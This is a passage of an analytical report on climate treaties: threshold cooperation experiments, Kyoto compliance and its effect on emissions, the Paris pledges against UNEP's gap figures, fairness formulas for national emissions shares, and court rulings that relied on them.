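This changes if the threshold is equally likely to be any number of chips between 100 and 200. Each chip above 100 then lowers the risk by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. With the usual €0.05, a player gains €0.20 from contributing a chip that costs €1. The temptation to free ride therefore returns, even though the group still gains €2 from each chip.

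The students behaved much as this reasoning predicts. When they knew the threshold, 18 of 20 groups avoided catastrophe, including all ten that knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20. When they did not know the threshold, 16 of 20 groups contributed so little that catastrophe was certain, and the other four still faced a risk of at least 80%. Average contributions were over 150 chips with a known threshold and under 80 with an unknown one.

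Players pledged slightly more when they did not know the threshold, but most then contributed less than they had pledged. Among players who knew the threshold, 98% contributed at least as much as they had pledged. Both groups made the same form of pledge, so the difference came from whether players had a reason to keep it.

Barrett and Dannenberg argue that scientists cannot remove most of the uncertainty about climate thresholds. They propose that negotiators instead create a similar incentive through the treaty, for example with trade restrictions like those in the Montreal Protocol. The experimental result would apply to AI only if AI's dangers began at a point that governments could identify.

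### Students and states

*How Well do Economic Games Model Collective Climate Action?*, a review of 165 sources by Martin, Timmons and Lunn, describes how games like these simplify the conflict between individual and collective interests. Differences between treatments are therefore more informative than contribution levels. The 83% contribution rate in Munich, for example, doesn't predict what governments would do under a common carbon price.

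Some of the simplifications probably make cooperation look too easy. Groups had two to ten members, and free riding generally becomes more tempting as groups grow. Players could also see exactly what everyone had contributed, whereas countries state their climate pledges in different units and from different base years. Finally, it is easier to give up small sums of money than to shrink a national coal industry. Players in Munich earned about €20 on average, and those in Singapore about 11 Singapore dollars.

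The games also leave out domestic politics, which can make international commitments either harder or easier to keep. A player who accepts a deal carries it out, but the US delegation accepted a target at Kyoto that the Senate would not have ratified. Voters can also punish a government for breaking its word, while the anonymous players in Singapore had no reputation to lose outside the game. This may be why public criticism looks more effective in research outside the laboratory. UC San Diego's *naming and shaming can be effective to get countries to act* describes a 2023 study which concluded that such criticism can push many countries to uphold their pledges. That finding is compatible with the Singapore experiment, since a government can uphold a pledge that requires very little effort.

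The Model United Nations conferences partially test whether students can stand in for states. Delegates prepared for almost eight hours on average, and most of the individual cuts they chose were close to the countries' actual Paris pledges. However, they may have copied the pledges they found in their research, and the other committees can't be checked in a similar way because no government has negotiated a global carbon price.

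## Emissions and compliance under Kyoto and Paris

Every country that kept its Kyoto target to the end met it, but the targets were so loose that this is weak evidence that the treaty had any effect. The most favorable statistical estimate is that Kyoto lowered its members' emissions by about 7%, while other economists find no clear effect. Projections of warming have fallen since governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, but nobody can tell how much of the fall the agreement caused. Countries' pledges under the agreement remain far too weak to meet its temperature goal.

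Meeting a target is different from reducing emissions. A country can meet a lax target without doing anything, or miss a demanding one despite making real cuts. Even if every country meets its target, the combined cuts may be too small.

### How countries met their Kyoto targets

A Kyoto target worked as a five-year budget. A country that emitted 100 units in 1990 and accepted a 6% cut could emit 5 × 94 = 470 units between 2008 and 2012. If it emitted 490, it could still comply by buying 20 units from a country with some to spare, or by paying for projects that cut emissions abroad. It could also count some of the carbon its forests absorbed.

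Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period*, examined the final accounts of the 36 countries that took part throughout. Twenty-seven kept their own emissions within their targets. The other nine (Austria, Denmark, Iceland, Japan, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, Norway, Spain and Switzerland) exceeded theirs by a combined total of only about 1% of the emissions that Kyoto capped. They covered the excess with credits, so all 36 countries complied.

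Under Kyoto, a country could comply without cutting its own emissions, as Japan did. Japan's target was a 6% cut from its base-year level, but its emissions averaged 1.4% above that level. It then counted 3.9 percentage points for forests and 5.9 for purchased credits, for an official cut of 8.4%.

Together, the 36 countries emitted 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than their targets allowed. Shishlov and colleagues attribute 2.2 billion of that to "hot air", the surplus allowances of Russia, Ukraine and other formerly communist countries whose economies collapsed after 1990. Generous rules for counting forests contributed 0.4 billion. If the United States and Canada had taken part, they would have used up a net 1 billion.

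None of these factors would have caused an overall shortfall by itself, which is the main reason the study gives a fairly favorable picture, but several of them together would have. Without the hot air and the forest rules, the group would have been about 0.2 billion tonnes over its limit, and the 0.3 billion a year of credits from projects in developing countries could have covered that. If the United States and Canada had also been included, the group would have been about 0.9 billion over even after using those credits. This arithmetic is rough because countries would have behaved differently under tighter rules, but it suggests that Kyoto's perfect record depended on a lot of slack.

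The recession also made the targets easier to meet. The five-year period began in 2008, as the financial crisis was cutting industrial output, and emissions in developed countries fell sharply in 2009. Because the budget covered all five years together, low emissions in that year allowed countries to emit more in the others. The size of the effect is hard to estimate because nobody knows how fast these economies would otherwise have grown.

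Some of the purchased credits also probably did not represent any additional reduction in emissions. Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), at the Stockholm Environment Institute, judged that this was true of about three-quarters of the credits from joint implementation, the Kyoto scheme for projects in other developed countries, mostly Russia and Ukraine. A country could use such a credit to cover a tonne of its own emissions and comply with the protocol without reducing total emissions.

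### Canada's withdrawal

Canada is not among the 36 because it withdrew from Kyoto. It had accepted a 6% cut, but its emissions were nearly a fifth above their 1990 level when it announced its withdrawal in December 2011. The environment minister, Peter Kent, said meeting the target would require spending about C$14 billion on credits from other countries. Kyoto allowed any party to leave on a year's notice, so Canada's withdrawal took effect in December 2012, about two weeks before the five-year period ended and well before anyone would have judged its compliance.

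Under Kyoto, a country that missed its emissions target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus another 30%. This penalty was to be deducted from the country's emissions allowance for that period, so it could only affect countries that accepted a new target. Canada had already said it would refuse one.

A compliance rate of 100% looks much less impressive when the country with the largest failure can leave the agreement and not be counted. This fits Barrett's view that keeping countries in an agreement is harder than making members comply.

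### Whether Kyoto lowered emissions

To measure Kyoto's effect, economists have to estimate what its members would have emitted without it. One way is the synthetic control method, which compares a country that had a target with a weighted blend of countries that had none. Researchers choose the weights so that the blend's emissions before Kyoto match the country's. Suppose both emit 100 units before Kyoto, and afterward the blend's emissions rise to 110 while the country's rise only to 102. The estimated effect is a reduction of 8 units, or about 7%, even though the country's emissions went up.

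In *The Kyoto protocol* (2019), the economist Nada Maamoun used a generalized version of this method. It estimates the trends that affect all countries, such as changes in fuel prices, and how strongly each country responded to them before the treaty. Researchers can then estimate an average effect across many countries. Maamoun found that emissions in the industrialized countries that ratified Kyoto were about 7% below the level expected without it.

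In *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies*, Almer and Winkler applied the original method to the major emitters with binding targets, using data from US states as well as countries. They found very little evidence that the targets reduced emissions. They also warned that problems with country-level comparisons like these may invalidate the results of more traditional methods.

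These findings conflict less than they appear to. A gap of 7% in one country can easily come from a mild winter or a closed steelworks, so studies of individual countries often can't distinguish a modest effect from noise. Averaging over many countries can reveal it. But the average mixes countries that tried hard to cut emissions with countries whose economies were changing for other reasons, and a government that expected its emissions to fall anyway had more reason to ratify. An effect of a few percent is plausible but not well established.

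A country's emissions may also fall because production moves abroad, as when a factory closes in Germany and reopens in China. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr, in *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations* (2012), also estimated that Kyoto lowered its members' domestic emissions by about 7%. But they found no change in the members' carbon footprints, which include the emissions from making imported goods. If they are right, Kyoto moved emissions abroad and did not reduce the world total. The other studies would then overstate Kyoto's effect, because some of the emissions would have moved to the countries they compare members with.

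Kyoto's collective goal was to cut developed countries' emissions by at least 5%. According to figures from Shishlov and colleagues, the full group, including the United States and Canada, would have emitted 1.4 billion tonnes a year less than its targets allowed. Most of the reduction came from the collapse of the Soviet economy, so the goal was within reach even though the group's largest member, the United States, never tried to meet it. World emissions kept rising, mainly in countries without targets.

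### What the Paris pledges add up to

Paris solved much of Kyoto's participation problem, and nearly every country has submitted at least one pledge. It is too early to judge compliance, because most of these first pledges, or NDCs, run to 2030. The United States, unusually, chose 2025 as its first target year and pledged to cut emissions 26% to 28% below their 2005 level. By 2024 it had cut them by about 20%, and they rose in 2025, so it almost certainly missed the target. It had no legal duty to meet it.

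The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares the pledges with the Paris temperature goal each year in its *Emissions Gap Report*. It published the 2026 edition on October 21, and Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reproduces much of the executive summary. UNEP finds that warming can no longer be kept to 1.5 °C without a substantial overshoot. Its new benchmark is the lowest overshoot still possible, in which warming peaks at 1.7–1.8 °C and returns to about 1.5 °C by 2100.

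| Change in world emissions from 2025 | By 2030 | By 2035 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If countries fully carry out their new NDCs | −5% to −8% | −11% to −15% |
| Needed to stay below 2 °C | −11% | −24% |
| Needed for the lowest overshoot of 1.5 °C | −18% | −45% |

The pledges fall well short of even the easier path. In 2035 they would leave emissions 6 billion tonnes above the path below 2 °C and 16 billion above the path with the lowest overshoot, assuming that poorer countries receive the support on which some of their pledges depend. The second gap would have been 25 billion under the benchmark in the 2025 edition. It is about a third smaller because UNEP changed the benchmark, not because governments made progress. UNEP moved the starting date for deep cuts from 2020 to 2025 because the earlier path had become impossible.

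### Why the 2026 warming projection is higher

UNEP also uses emissions to estimate warming this century. Each figure in the table is a level that warming has about a two-thirds chance of staying below.

| UNEP report | Current policies | All NDCs met | Net-zero targets met too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 3.1 °C | 2.6–2.8 °C | 1.9 °C |
| 2025 | 2.8 °C | 2.3–2.5 °C | 1.9 °C |
| 2026 | 2.8 °C | 2.6 °C | 2.1 °C |

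The 2025 projection was 2.5 °C of warming if countries carried out only the pledges that do not depend on outside support, and 2.3 °C if they also carried out those that do. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground in fight to curb climate change* (2026), reports that projected warming rose by about 0.1 °C from 2025 to 2026, which implies a comparison with the 2.5 °C figure.

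UNEP attributes the increase to the United States leaving the Paris Agreement and to researchers revising their estimates of past emissions. IIASA, an Austrian research institute whose staff worked on the UNEP report, says in *New UN report lays out emissions cuts needed for return to 1.5°C* (2026) that the past year's new NDCs made a negligible difference.

UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) anticipated the US effect. It still counted the American pledge but warned that removing it would add about 0.1 °C. It also attributed a third of that year's 0.3 °C improvement to changes in method. Subtracting both leaves only about 0.1 °C for everything the other countries had newly pledged or done.

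The calculation removes the American pledge from the total but doesn't measure how the withdrawal affected American emissions. The projection under current policies stayed at 2.8 °C, so much of the apparent deterioration comes from removing a pledge that the United States was already unlikely to keep.

Full compliance with the NDCs would lower warming by only 0.2 °C compared with current policies. Some pledges, like Russia's Kyoto target, are weaker than the emissions already expected, and Climate Action Tracker has to replace them when it adds up national targets. Its own estimate, in *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), is also 2.6 °C of warming if countries meet their 2030 and 2035 targets.

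### Whether the ratchet worked

The ratchet seemed to work in the round due in 2020. The EU raised its 2030 target from a 40% cut to 55%, and the United States, which had just returned to the agreement, promised a cut of 50% to 52% by 2030. But a country could weaken its pledge without changing the headline percentage. Brazil left its pledge of a 43% cut from 2005 levels unchanged but revised its estimate of 2005 emissions from about 2.1 to 2.8 billion tonnes, which raised its permitted emissions in 2030 from 1.2 to 1.6 billion. Brazil restored the earlier level of ambition in 2023.

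In Glasgow in 2021, governments asked one another to strengthen their 2030 targets within a year. The UN climate secretariat counted only 24 new or updated NDCs by the following autumn.

The next round, with targets for 2035, was due in February 2025. Only 13 parties submitted on time. By the end of September, UNEP counted 60 parties that had submitted or announced a target, which together produced 63% of world emissions. In October 2026, more than a year and a half after the deadline, about a third of countries had still not submitted. Climate Action Tracker considers the round closed and finds that it did not meaningfully improve the outlook. Its projection for the 2030 and 2035 targets did not change, and it judges that overall action has stalled for five years.

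Each American pledge under the Paris Agreement was stronger on paper than the last, but this ratchet did not keep the country in the agreement or prevent its emissions from rising. In December 2024 the outgoing Biden administration raised the US target again, to a cut of 61% to 66% by 2035. A month later Donald Trump ordered the country's second withdrawal from the agreement, which took effect in January 2026. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's, and UNEP attributes the rise to electricity demand and a recovery in coal power. Changes of government explain both the stronger pledges and the withdrawals better than the Paris procedure does.

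Supporters of the ratchet can reply that several large emitters did raise their pledges on schedule. China had previously promised only that its emissions would stop growing. In 2025 it made its first pledge of an absolute cut, of 7% to 10% from peak emissions by 2035. Without a deadline, it might have made this pledge later or not at all. But the cut is modest, the peak is unspecified, and a pledge that a government expects to exceed comfortably is hard to count as a success for the ratchet.

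Governments have also failed to tighten the rules for writing pledges. At the COP31 climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, they could not agree on guidance about what an NDC must contain. They had postponed the question in 2018 and 2024. Countries can choose which gases and sectors their pledges cover and which base year they use, and Brazil's revision shows how much these choices can matter. The conference decides by consensus, so countries that want to keep that freedom can block a common standard.

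### The missing comparison

According to UNEP, projected warming has fallen since 2015, when it was 3–3.5 °C, and world emissions have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016, compared with 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015. The Paris Agreement didn't necessarily cause these improvements, though its defenders often cite changes like these as its achievements.

The methods that economists used for Kyoto don't work for Paris because they need similar countries outside the agreement, and almost every country joined. The United States has both joined and left, but it is a single case, and the administrations that withdrew also dismantled climate policies at home. Comparing its emissions inside and outside the agreement would therefore mostly measure differences between presidents' domestic policies.

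The size of the fall is also uncertain. Before the Paris conference, Climate Action Tracker projected warming of 2.7 °C or more under the pledges, and it now projects 2.6 °C under the 2030 and 2035 targets. Its methods have changed since, so the two figures are only roughly comparable, but they are consistent with a much smaller improvement than UNEP's figures suggest.

Cheap renewable energy is the main rival explanation. The world added three times as much renewable power capacity between 2013 and 2025 as forecasters in 2015 had expected, and seven times as much solar, according to Xinhua's summary of the 2026 UNEP report. Prices were already falling before Paris, partly because Germany had subsidized solar power since 2000 and Chinese manufacturers had expanded to meet the demand. If an agreement helped lower prices, it may have been Kyoto, under which Germany had a demanding target.

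UNEP has better evidence that climate policies work. Of 69 large drops in emissions in countries or individual sectors between 2000 and 2020, 63 came within two years of a new or stronger climate policy. But this count starts from the drops, so it leaves out policies that achieved nothing. Most of those 20 years also came before Paris, and governments can pass climate laws without a treaty. The finding supports the claim that national policy reduces emissions, but it is evidence for Paris only where Paris caused the policy.

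Net-zero targets, under which a country promises to remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as it emits, are the most plausible case of such an effect. At Paris, governments asked the UN's scientific panel for a report on 1.5 °C of warming. The panel reported in 2018 that carbon dioxide emissions would have to reach net zero around 2050, and dozens of governments then adopted roughly that date. It is hard to imagine so many choosing the same target without the agreement. Meeting these targets would lower projected warming from 2.6 to 2.1 °C, a larger reduction than the one from current policies to the NDCs. But most of the targets are due around mid-century, long after the governments that set them will have left office.

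## Whether fairness formulas guide how climate pledges are judged

Researchers and campaigners still use fairness formulas to assess climate pledges, and courts have sometimes relied on numbers derived from them. Governments call their own pledges fair but rarely calculate a fair share, even for themselves. There is little evidence that a poor rating has led any government to pledge more. Formulas have most clearly affected national policy through court cases in the Netherlands and Germany.

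### How one pledge can pass and fail

Suppose countries A, B and C emit 60, 30 and 10 units a year and must share a limit of 60. A has 20% of their combined population, B has 30% and C has 50%.

| | A | B | C | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emissions now | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 |
| Grandfathering | 36 | 18 | 6 | 60 |
| Equal shares per person | 12 | 18 | 30 | 60 |
| Whichever rule suits the country best | 36 | 18 | 30 | 84 |

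If A pledges to emit no more than 30 units, its limit is 6 units lower than grandfathering requires but two and a half times its equal share. A newspaper could accurately report either comparison.

When each country uses the rule that suits it best, the allowances add up to 84 units, 40% over the limit. Every government could then claim to be doing its fair share while the world missed its target. Rajamani, Jeffery and colleagues (2021) made a similar calculation for real countries in *National ‘fair shares’ in reducing greenhouse gas emissions*. Under the rules they consider legitimate, the most generous shares that each country could claim add up to 63 billion tonnes for 2030. Keeping warming below 1.8 °C would allow about 32 billion.

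Pledges can still be graded by starting every country at the top of its range and moving each one the same fraction of the way down, until the allocations add up to the available total. A's range runs from 12 to 36 and C's from 6 to 30, while B gets 18 under both rules. Moving halfway down gives A 24 units, B 18 and C 18, which add up to 60. A's pledge of 30 now fails. But A still gets more than three times as much per person as C, because the result is halfway between grandfathering and equal shares.

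### How the main indices grade pledges

The best-known ratings used a more elaborate version of this method until August 2021. Climate Action Tracker collected more than 40 studies of how to share out emissions and sorted them into seven categories, such as historical responsibility and equal emissions per person, according to its *Comparability of effort*. For each country, it dropped the most lenient and the strictest category and treated the rest as the country's fair-share range. It then divided the range according to how much the world would warm if every government pledged at the same relative point in its own range. A pledge near the lenient end could be rated "insufficient" even if it was fair by some principle.

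These ranges were wide. Singapore's range for 2030 ran from roughly its 2000 emissions to below zero, a level it could reach only by paying for cuts elsewhere or removing carbon from the air.

*CAT rating methodology* (2021) gives two reasons why Climate Action Tracker changed its method in September 2021. Ethiopia, Kenya and the Gambia were getting good fair-share ratings while their emissions stayed level or rose, which the world could no longer sustain. Many rich countries' fair shares required cuts so deep that they were very unlikely to achieve them at home. The ratings therefore now also compare each country with a "modelled domestic pathway", the cuts it would make if the world reduced emissions wherever that was cheapest. The overall grade is thus only partly a judgment about fairness. To reach it, Climate Action Tracker averages its ratings of targets and policies, counts climate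 finance where relevant, and chooses the lower grade when a country falls between two.

The Civil Society Equity Review, a coalition of campaign groups, chose its principles openly, after discussion among its members. Its calculations count only income above a threshold, usually $7,500 a year per person, so a country of very poor people is counted as having almost no capacity to contribute. They also count past emissions, except those needed for a basic standard of living. If a country's residents have 30% of the world's income above the threshold, and the country produced 40% of the past emissions that count, then with equal weights it should provide 35% of the global effort. If the world has to cut emissions by 40 units, the country's fair share is 14, and it can make those cuts at home or pay for them abroad.

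In 2015 the Civil Society Equity Review coalition judged that the American and EU pledges amounted to about a fifth of their fair shares and Japan's to about a tenth, while most developing countries had pledged roughly their share or more. The coalition's *Inequity, Inequality, Inaction* (2025) assesses the newest pledges. More than 350 groups endorsed it, according to CIDSE, a network of Catholic development agencies.

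In *Equitable mitigation to achieve the Paris Agreement goals* (2017), Yann Robiou du Pont and colleagues calculated national emissions allowances under five fairness rules and compared each pledge with all five. The EU's pledge appeared fairer than India's or China's, a result that others repeated even when they found it surprising.

His later results are much less favorable to rich countries, partly because the calculation starts from a different point. Most studies give a country a path that begins at its present emissions and reaches a fair level later. *Effect of discontinuous fair-share emissions allocations immediately based on equity* (Robiou du Pont, Dekker and colleagues, 2025) shows that such paths reward past inaction, and that the reward grows each time researchers update them.

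Suppose Country A has ten years to cut its emissions in a straight line from 60 units to its equal share of 12. Its allowance after five years is 36. If it has cut nothing by then and researchers draw a new path from its present emissions, its allowance for that year rises to 60. Robiou du Pont's alternative gives A only 12 units from the start. Since A can't cut 48 units immediately, it would have to pay for reductions in other countries.

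With this approach, an earlier version of the paper, *Effects of emissions allocations and ambition assessments immediately based on equity*, attributed most of the world's shortfall to the targets of the G7 countries, Russia and China. China therefore scores badly by both methods, but the rich countries don't look like the leaders with this one.

### The objection to hidden value choices

Seventeen researchers and philosophers sharply criticized the 2017 ranking in *Comment on cascading biases against poorer countries* (Kartha, Athanasiou and colleagues, 2018), arguing that its methods favored rich countries from the start. One of the ranking's five rules, "constant emission ratio", was grandfathering under another name. It gives an American nine times the allowance of an Indian. Robiou du Pont and colleagues had included the rule because many developed countries implicitly follow it, but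 Kartha and colleagues did not think that justified including it in a survey of fairness.

Two of the other rules also contained grandfathering, because they moved countries only gradually from their present emissions to equal shares or to shares based on ability to pay. World emissions have to fall fast, so countries would use much of the remaining budget early, while their shares still depended mainly on present emissions. As a result, the study grandfathered nearly half of the budget. It also left out a category of rules based only on responsibility for past emissions, which would have favored poorer countries.

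Dooley, Holz and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical choices behind quantifications of fair contributions under the Paris Agreement*, extended the criticism to the whole field. They reviewed 16 studies and found that ten presented their results as neutral, some by averaging many rules and others by claiming that the UN's scientific panel on climate change had endorsed their categories. They criticized Climate Action Tracker for discarding "outliers", which could remove whole ethical positions from a country's range.

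Dooley and colleagues also argue that some principles can't sensibly be averaged. One principle guarantees poor people enough to meet their basic needs, while grandfathering preserves rich countries' existing advantage. In the worked case, the compromise of 24, 18 and 18 units is halfway between two rules, but neither principle supports those numbers. They also don't accept equal shares per person as an adequate rule, because it ignores differences in need, wealth and past emissions.

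Their demand that researchers state their values is hard to dispute, since the choice of rule decides whether A's pledge passes. They also demand that everyone exclude grandfathering, which is more contestable. They report that grandfathering has little support among moral philosophers, but that is an argument about fairness, and a government that disagrees will ignore any index built on it. A study can reasonably report how a pledge compares with grandfathering, as long as it keeps that comparison out of any fairness score.

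The critics also had a rival method. Holz, Kartha and Athanasiou developed the calculations that the Civil Society Equity Review uses, and Dooley and colleagues count that work among the six studies that were open about their ethics. Their method is more open about its choices, but the income threshold and the weights still had to be chosen.

### Using law to narrow the choice

Rajamani and colleagues accept much of this criticism but think environmental law can rule out some formulas. They tested formulas against principles that governments have already endorsed in treaties and declarations, such as common but differentiated responsibilities and sustainable development. They kept those based on past emissions, ability to pay, need and equal shares per person, although they concede that no specific environmental principle supports equal shares. They rejected least-cost formulas and those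 that relied heavily on grandfathering.

That still left each country with a wide range of allowed emissions. They therefore used further norms, including the duty to prevent harm and the Paris temperature goal, to argue that no government may choose the lenient end of its range. Every country would have to move 56% of the way down its range to keep warming below 1.8 °C, or 72% for 1.5 °C. On this basis, the United States and Japan should have about zero emissions in 2030, and Germany, France and Britain should have negative emissions. Among the G20 countries, only India and Indonesia could emit more than in 2010.

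The legal test had less effect than its prominence suggests, since removing the rules it rejected lowered the top of the range for countries such as Japan and the United States by only a few percent. Most of the tightening came from moving every country down by the same fraction. That step treats all countries alike, so it is hard to derive from a principle of differentiated responsibilities.

The shares for 1.5 °C also look odd when converted into tonnes per person, as Azar and Johansson (2024) did in *Climate justice and a fair allocation of national greenhouse gas emissions*. Australia, Canada, Russia and Saudi Arabia got roughly 5 to 8 tonnes. India and Ghana got between 2.2 and 2.5, less than the world average of 2.8, although they are poorer and have emitted far less. Sweden and Britain got about minus 5, and Cuba got minus 17. Azar and Johansson suspect that some grandfathering remained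 in the underlying studies.

The worked case suggests how that could happen if responsibility for past emissions replaces grandfathering. If A produced 75% of past emissions, B 20% and C 5%, they must cut 30, 8 and 2 units of the required 40, which leaves them 30, 22 and 8. Equal shares still give them 12, 18 and 30. The midpoints of these new ranges are 21 units for A, 20 for B and 19 for C. A gets nearly three times as much per person as C, even though both rules are respectable and neither is grandfathering. This happens because the responsibility rule subtracts cuts from present emissions, so a country that emits little now can't receive much. Rajamani and colleagues acknowledge that almost all such calculations contain some grandfathering because they start from a country's historical emissions.

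These problems affect anyone who wants to use the numbers in court. Azar and Johansson point out that nobody can accept Sweden's share and reject Saudi Arabia's, because a larger allowance for one country means less for the others. They prefer simple rules whose results people can explain, but that still leaves the choice of rule open. By their account, Sweden's target is roughly fair under equal shares per person and far too weak under ability to pay. Under a rule that equalizes countries' total emissions per person over time, the target is fair if the count starts in the mid-1990s, but if it starts in the 1970s, Sweden has already used up its share.

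### How governments justify their own pledges

Governments agreed in 2014 to explain how their climate pledges were fair, and these explanations became part of the detailed Paris rules in 2018. Harald Winkler and colleagues examined the first explanations in *Countries start to explain how their climate contributions are fair* (2018). They found that governments often named indicators of fairness but rarely used them to calculate a fair emissions cut for themselves, and even more rarely for other countries.

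Rajamani and colleagues updated and extended that work to 168 NDCs submitted by the end of 2020. The table shows how many used each of the main justifications.

| Justification | NDCs |
| --- | --- |
| The country's share of world emissions is small | 111 |
| Emissions per person | 73 |
| It is a least developed country or a small island state | 61 |
| The pledge goes beyond its earlier efforts | 55 |
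| Responsibility for past emissions | 37 |
| Income per person | 27 |
| The pledge is in line with its own targets | 26 |
| Emissions per unit of GDP | 24 |
| The pledge follows a least-cost path | 8 |

The most common justification, that a country produces only a small share of world emissions, is one of the weakest. A hundred countries that each produce 0.3% of world emissions together produce 30%, so the argument fails if many of them use it. It may be reasonable for a very poor country or a small island, but 52 of the 111 were neither. Going beyond earlier efforts is not evidence of fairness either. If A promised to cut its emissions from 60 units to 58, it would make progress but still be far from its share under every rule in the worked case.

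Governments also tend to prefer principles that favor them, as they did in the 1990s. Vegard Tørstad and Håkon Sælen, in *Fairness in the climate negotiations* (2018), found that the fairness views in the first NDCs were still split between developed and developing countries. This self-interest makes it difficult to test whether fairness views affect ambition, because a government can choose its target first and find a principle to justify it afterward, and its pledge would read the same.

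Statistical studies link the ambition of pledges mainly to other influences. Tørstad, Sælen and Bøyum (2020), in *The domestic politics of international climate commitments*, found that more democratic countries and those more vulnerable to climate change made more ambitious pledges. Countries with larger economies or more income from coal made less ambitious ones. Such results depend partly on how researchers measure ambition, because a measure that sets a higher standard for rich countries will make them look less ambitious. The results are still a better guide to governments' motives than the principles governments cite to defend themselves.

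*The new NDCs for 2035* (2026), by the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL, compares 2035 pledges with several allocation formulas. Only five of the pledges it examined fit any of the allocations for 1.5 °C, but almost all fit at least one of those that would likely keep warming below 2 °C. Most governments can therefore find a formula that their pledge satisfies if they accept the weaker temperature limit.

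Estimates of what rich countries owe also depend heavily on the formula. In *Navigating the black box of fair national emissions targets*, Dekker, Daioglou and colleagues (2025) estimated that fair shares would require between $0.5 trillion and $7.4 trillion in international finance in 2030, a range that a finance minister could use to support almost any budget. More than a decade after governments first agreed to explain why their pledges are fair, Pelz (2025) sees a pressing need for practical guidance on how they should make that case.

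### Formulas in court

A review of how judges have used one fairness principle, *Common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities*, calls the case law "still nascent and at times inconsistent". Judges have generally been more willing to require a calculation than to choose the formula for it.

The first major court case came closest to applying a fairness formula. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order that the Urgenda foundation had won, requiring the Netherlands to cut its emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The judges based this duty on the rights to life and to private and family life. They took the 25% figure from a 2007 report by the UN's scientific panel, which gave a range of 25% to 40% for developed countries as a group. The panel had drawn that range from studies using several sharing formulas, including contraction and convergence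 and the EU's Triptych method.

The Dutch government objected that a range for the group did not bind the Netherlands. The judges replied that the government had not explained why a rich country with high emissions per person should do less than the group. The range came from several formulas. The judges did not choose among them, and by requiring only the bottom of the range they avoided most of the argument over which formula was right.

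Germany's constitutional court used a population-based formula in *Neubauer* (2021). The government's environmental advisers had calculated a national carbon budget from Germany's share of world population, about 1.1%, which left 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020 onward. The judges found that the country's climate law would let it use up nearly all of this by 2030, leaving younger people to face severe restrictions later. They treated the budget as a benchmark rather than a legal limit because the estimate was uncertain and the constitution did not prescribe a way to share emissions. They ruled against the law because it lacked adequate rules for cuts after 2030.

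The European Court of Human Rights went further in requiring numbers. In *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024), a case brought by an association of older Swiss women, it ruled that Switzerland's climate policy violated the right to private and family life. It held that a government must set a date for reaching net zero and quantify its emissions until then, with a carbon budget or an equivalent method. Switzerland argued that no agreed method existed for calculating a national budget. The judges were not persuaded. They cited an estimate, based on equal shares per person, that Swiss plans would exhaust the country's budget by about 2034, but they left the choice of method to Switzerland.

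On the same day, the court dismissed a case by young people from Portugal against more than 30 countries without judging its merits. According to Azar and Johansson, that case used essentially the same method as Climate Action Tracker. They say the same of a lawsuit by the Swedish youth group Aurora, which argued that Sweden's net emissions should be well below zero by 2030. Sweden's Supreme Court ruled in 2025 that the case could not proceed as the group had brought it. Both cases depended more on fair-share calculations than the successful ones did, but they failed on procedure, so no judge decided whether the calculations were sound.

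South Korea's Constitutional Court also avoided choosing a formula. In 2024 it let the country's 2030 target stand but told lawmakers to set targets for the years from 2031 to 2049. As in the German case, the court could find that targets were missing without deciding how large they should be.

In an advisory opinion of July 2025, the International Court of Justice concluded unanimously that governments do not have complete freedom over their pledges. Each must take care that its NDC reflects its highest possible ambition and can make an adequate contribution to the temperature goal. The judges said the standard would vary with a country's past emissions, level of development and circumstances. A formula could use these factors, but the judges did not specify how to weight them, so governments can still disagree about the result. An advisory opinion is also not directly binding, although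 judges elsewhere can draw on it.

National courts have continued to require targets. In January 2026 a district court in The Hague ruled for residents of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean, and gave the Netherlands 18 months to write binding targets for the whole economy into law.

Courts have been firmest in rejecting governments' most common excuse, that a small share of world emissions reduces a country's duty to act. Dutch and German judges both rejected it. Judges may agree on this point because it requires no formula.

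### From bad grades to bigger cuts

The Dutch and German rulings affected policy. The Dutch government closed a coal power plant in Amsterdam early to help meet the Urgenda order. Dutch emissions in 2020 were about 25% below their 1990 level, though the pandemic and a mild winter helped. Within months of *Neubauer*, Germany raised its target for 2030 from a 55% cut to 65% and moved its net-zero date from 2050 to 2045. Germany would probably have had to raise the 2030 target anyway, because the EU had just raised its own and an election was approaching, but the ruling made the change faster and probably larger.

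In Switzerland, by contrast, both houses of parliament criticized the Strasbourg ruling, and the government said it already met the ruling's requirements. In March 2025 the committee of European governments that supervises compliance with such rulings was still asking Switzerland to show that its policy rested on a quantified limit on emissions.

Litigation also works in only some countries. American judges dismissed *Juliana*, the best-known climate case against the federal government, without a trial, and no court is likely to order China's leaders to strengthen their pledge. The successful cases came mostly from wealthy democracies with strong courts, and several of those governments already had fairly ambitious targets.

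Outside the courts, it is harder to find a government that changed its pledge because of a fair-share grade. Climate Action Tracker has rated countries since 2009, but the latest round of pledges barely improved on the one before. Almost none of the 40 governments the tracker covers had updated their 2030 targets in the year before *Little change in warming outlook for four years* (2025) was published. The grades are therefore unlikely to have had a large effect, though governments might have done even less without them.

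In 2018 governments held the Talanoa Dialogue, a round of talks meant to raise ambition before the first global stocktake. Campaigners in the Civil Society Equity Review complained that the talks avoided any discussion of fair shares and had not led countries to raise their targets, and they think the two failures are connected. But before Paris, governments had already refused to let anyone assess their pledges against a fairness formula, so more discussion might have led to the same refusal.

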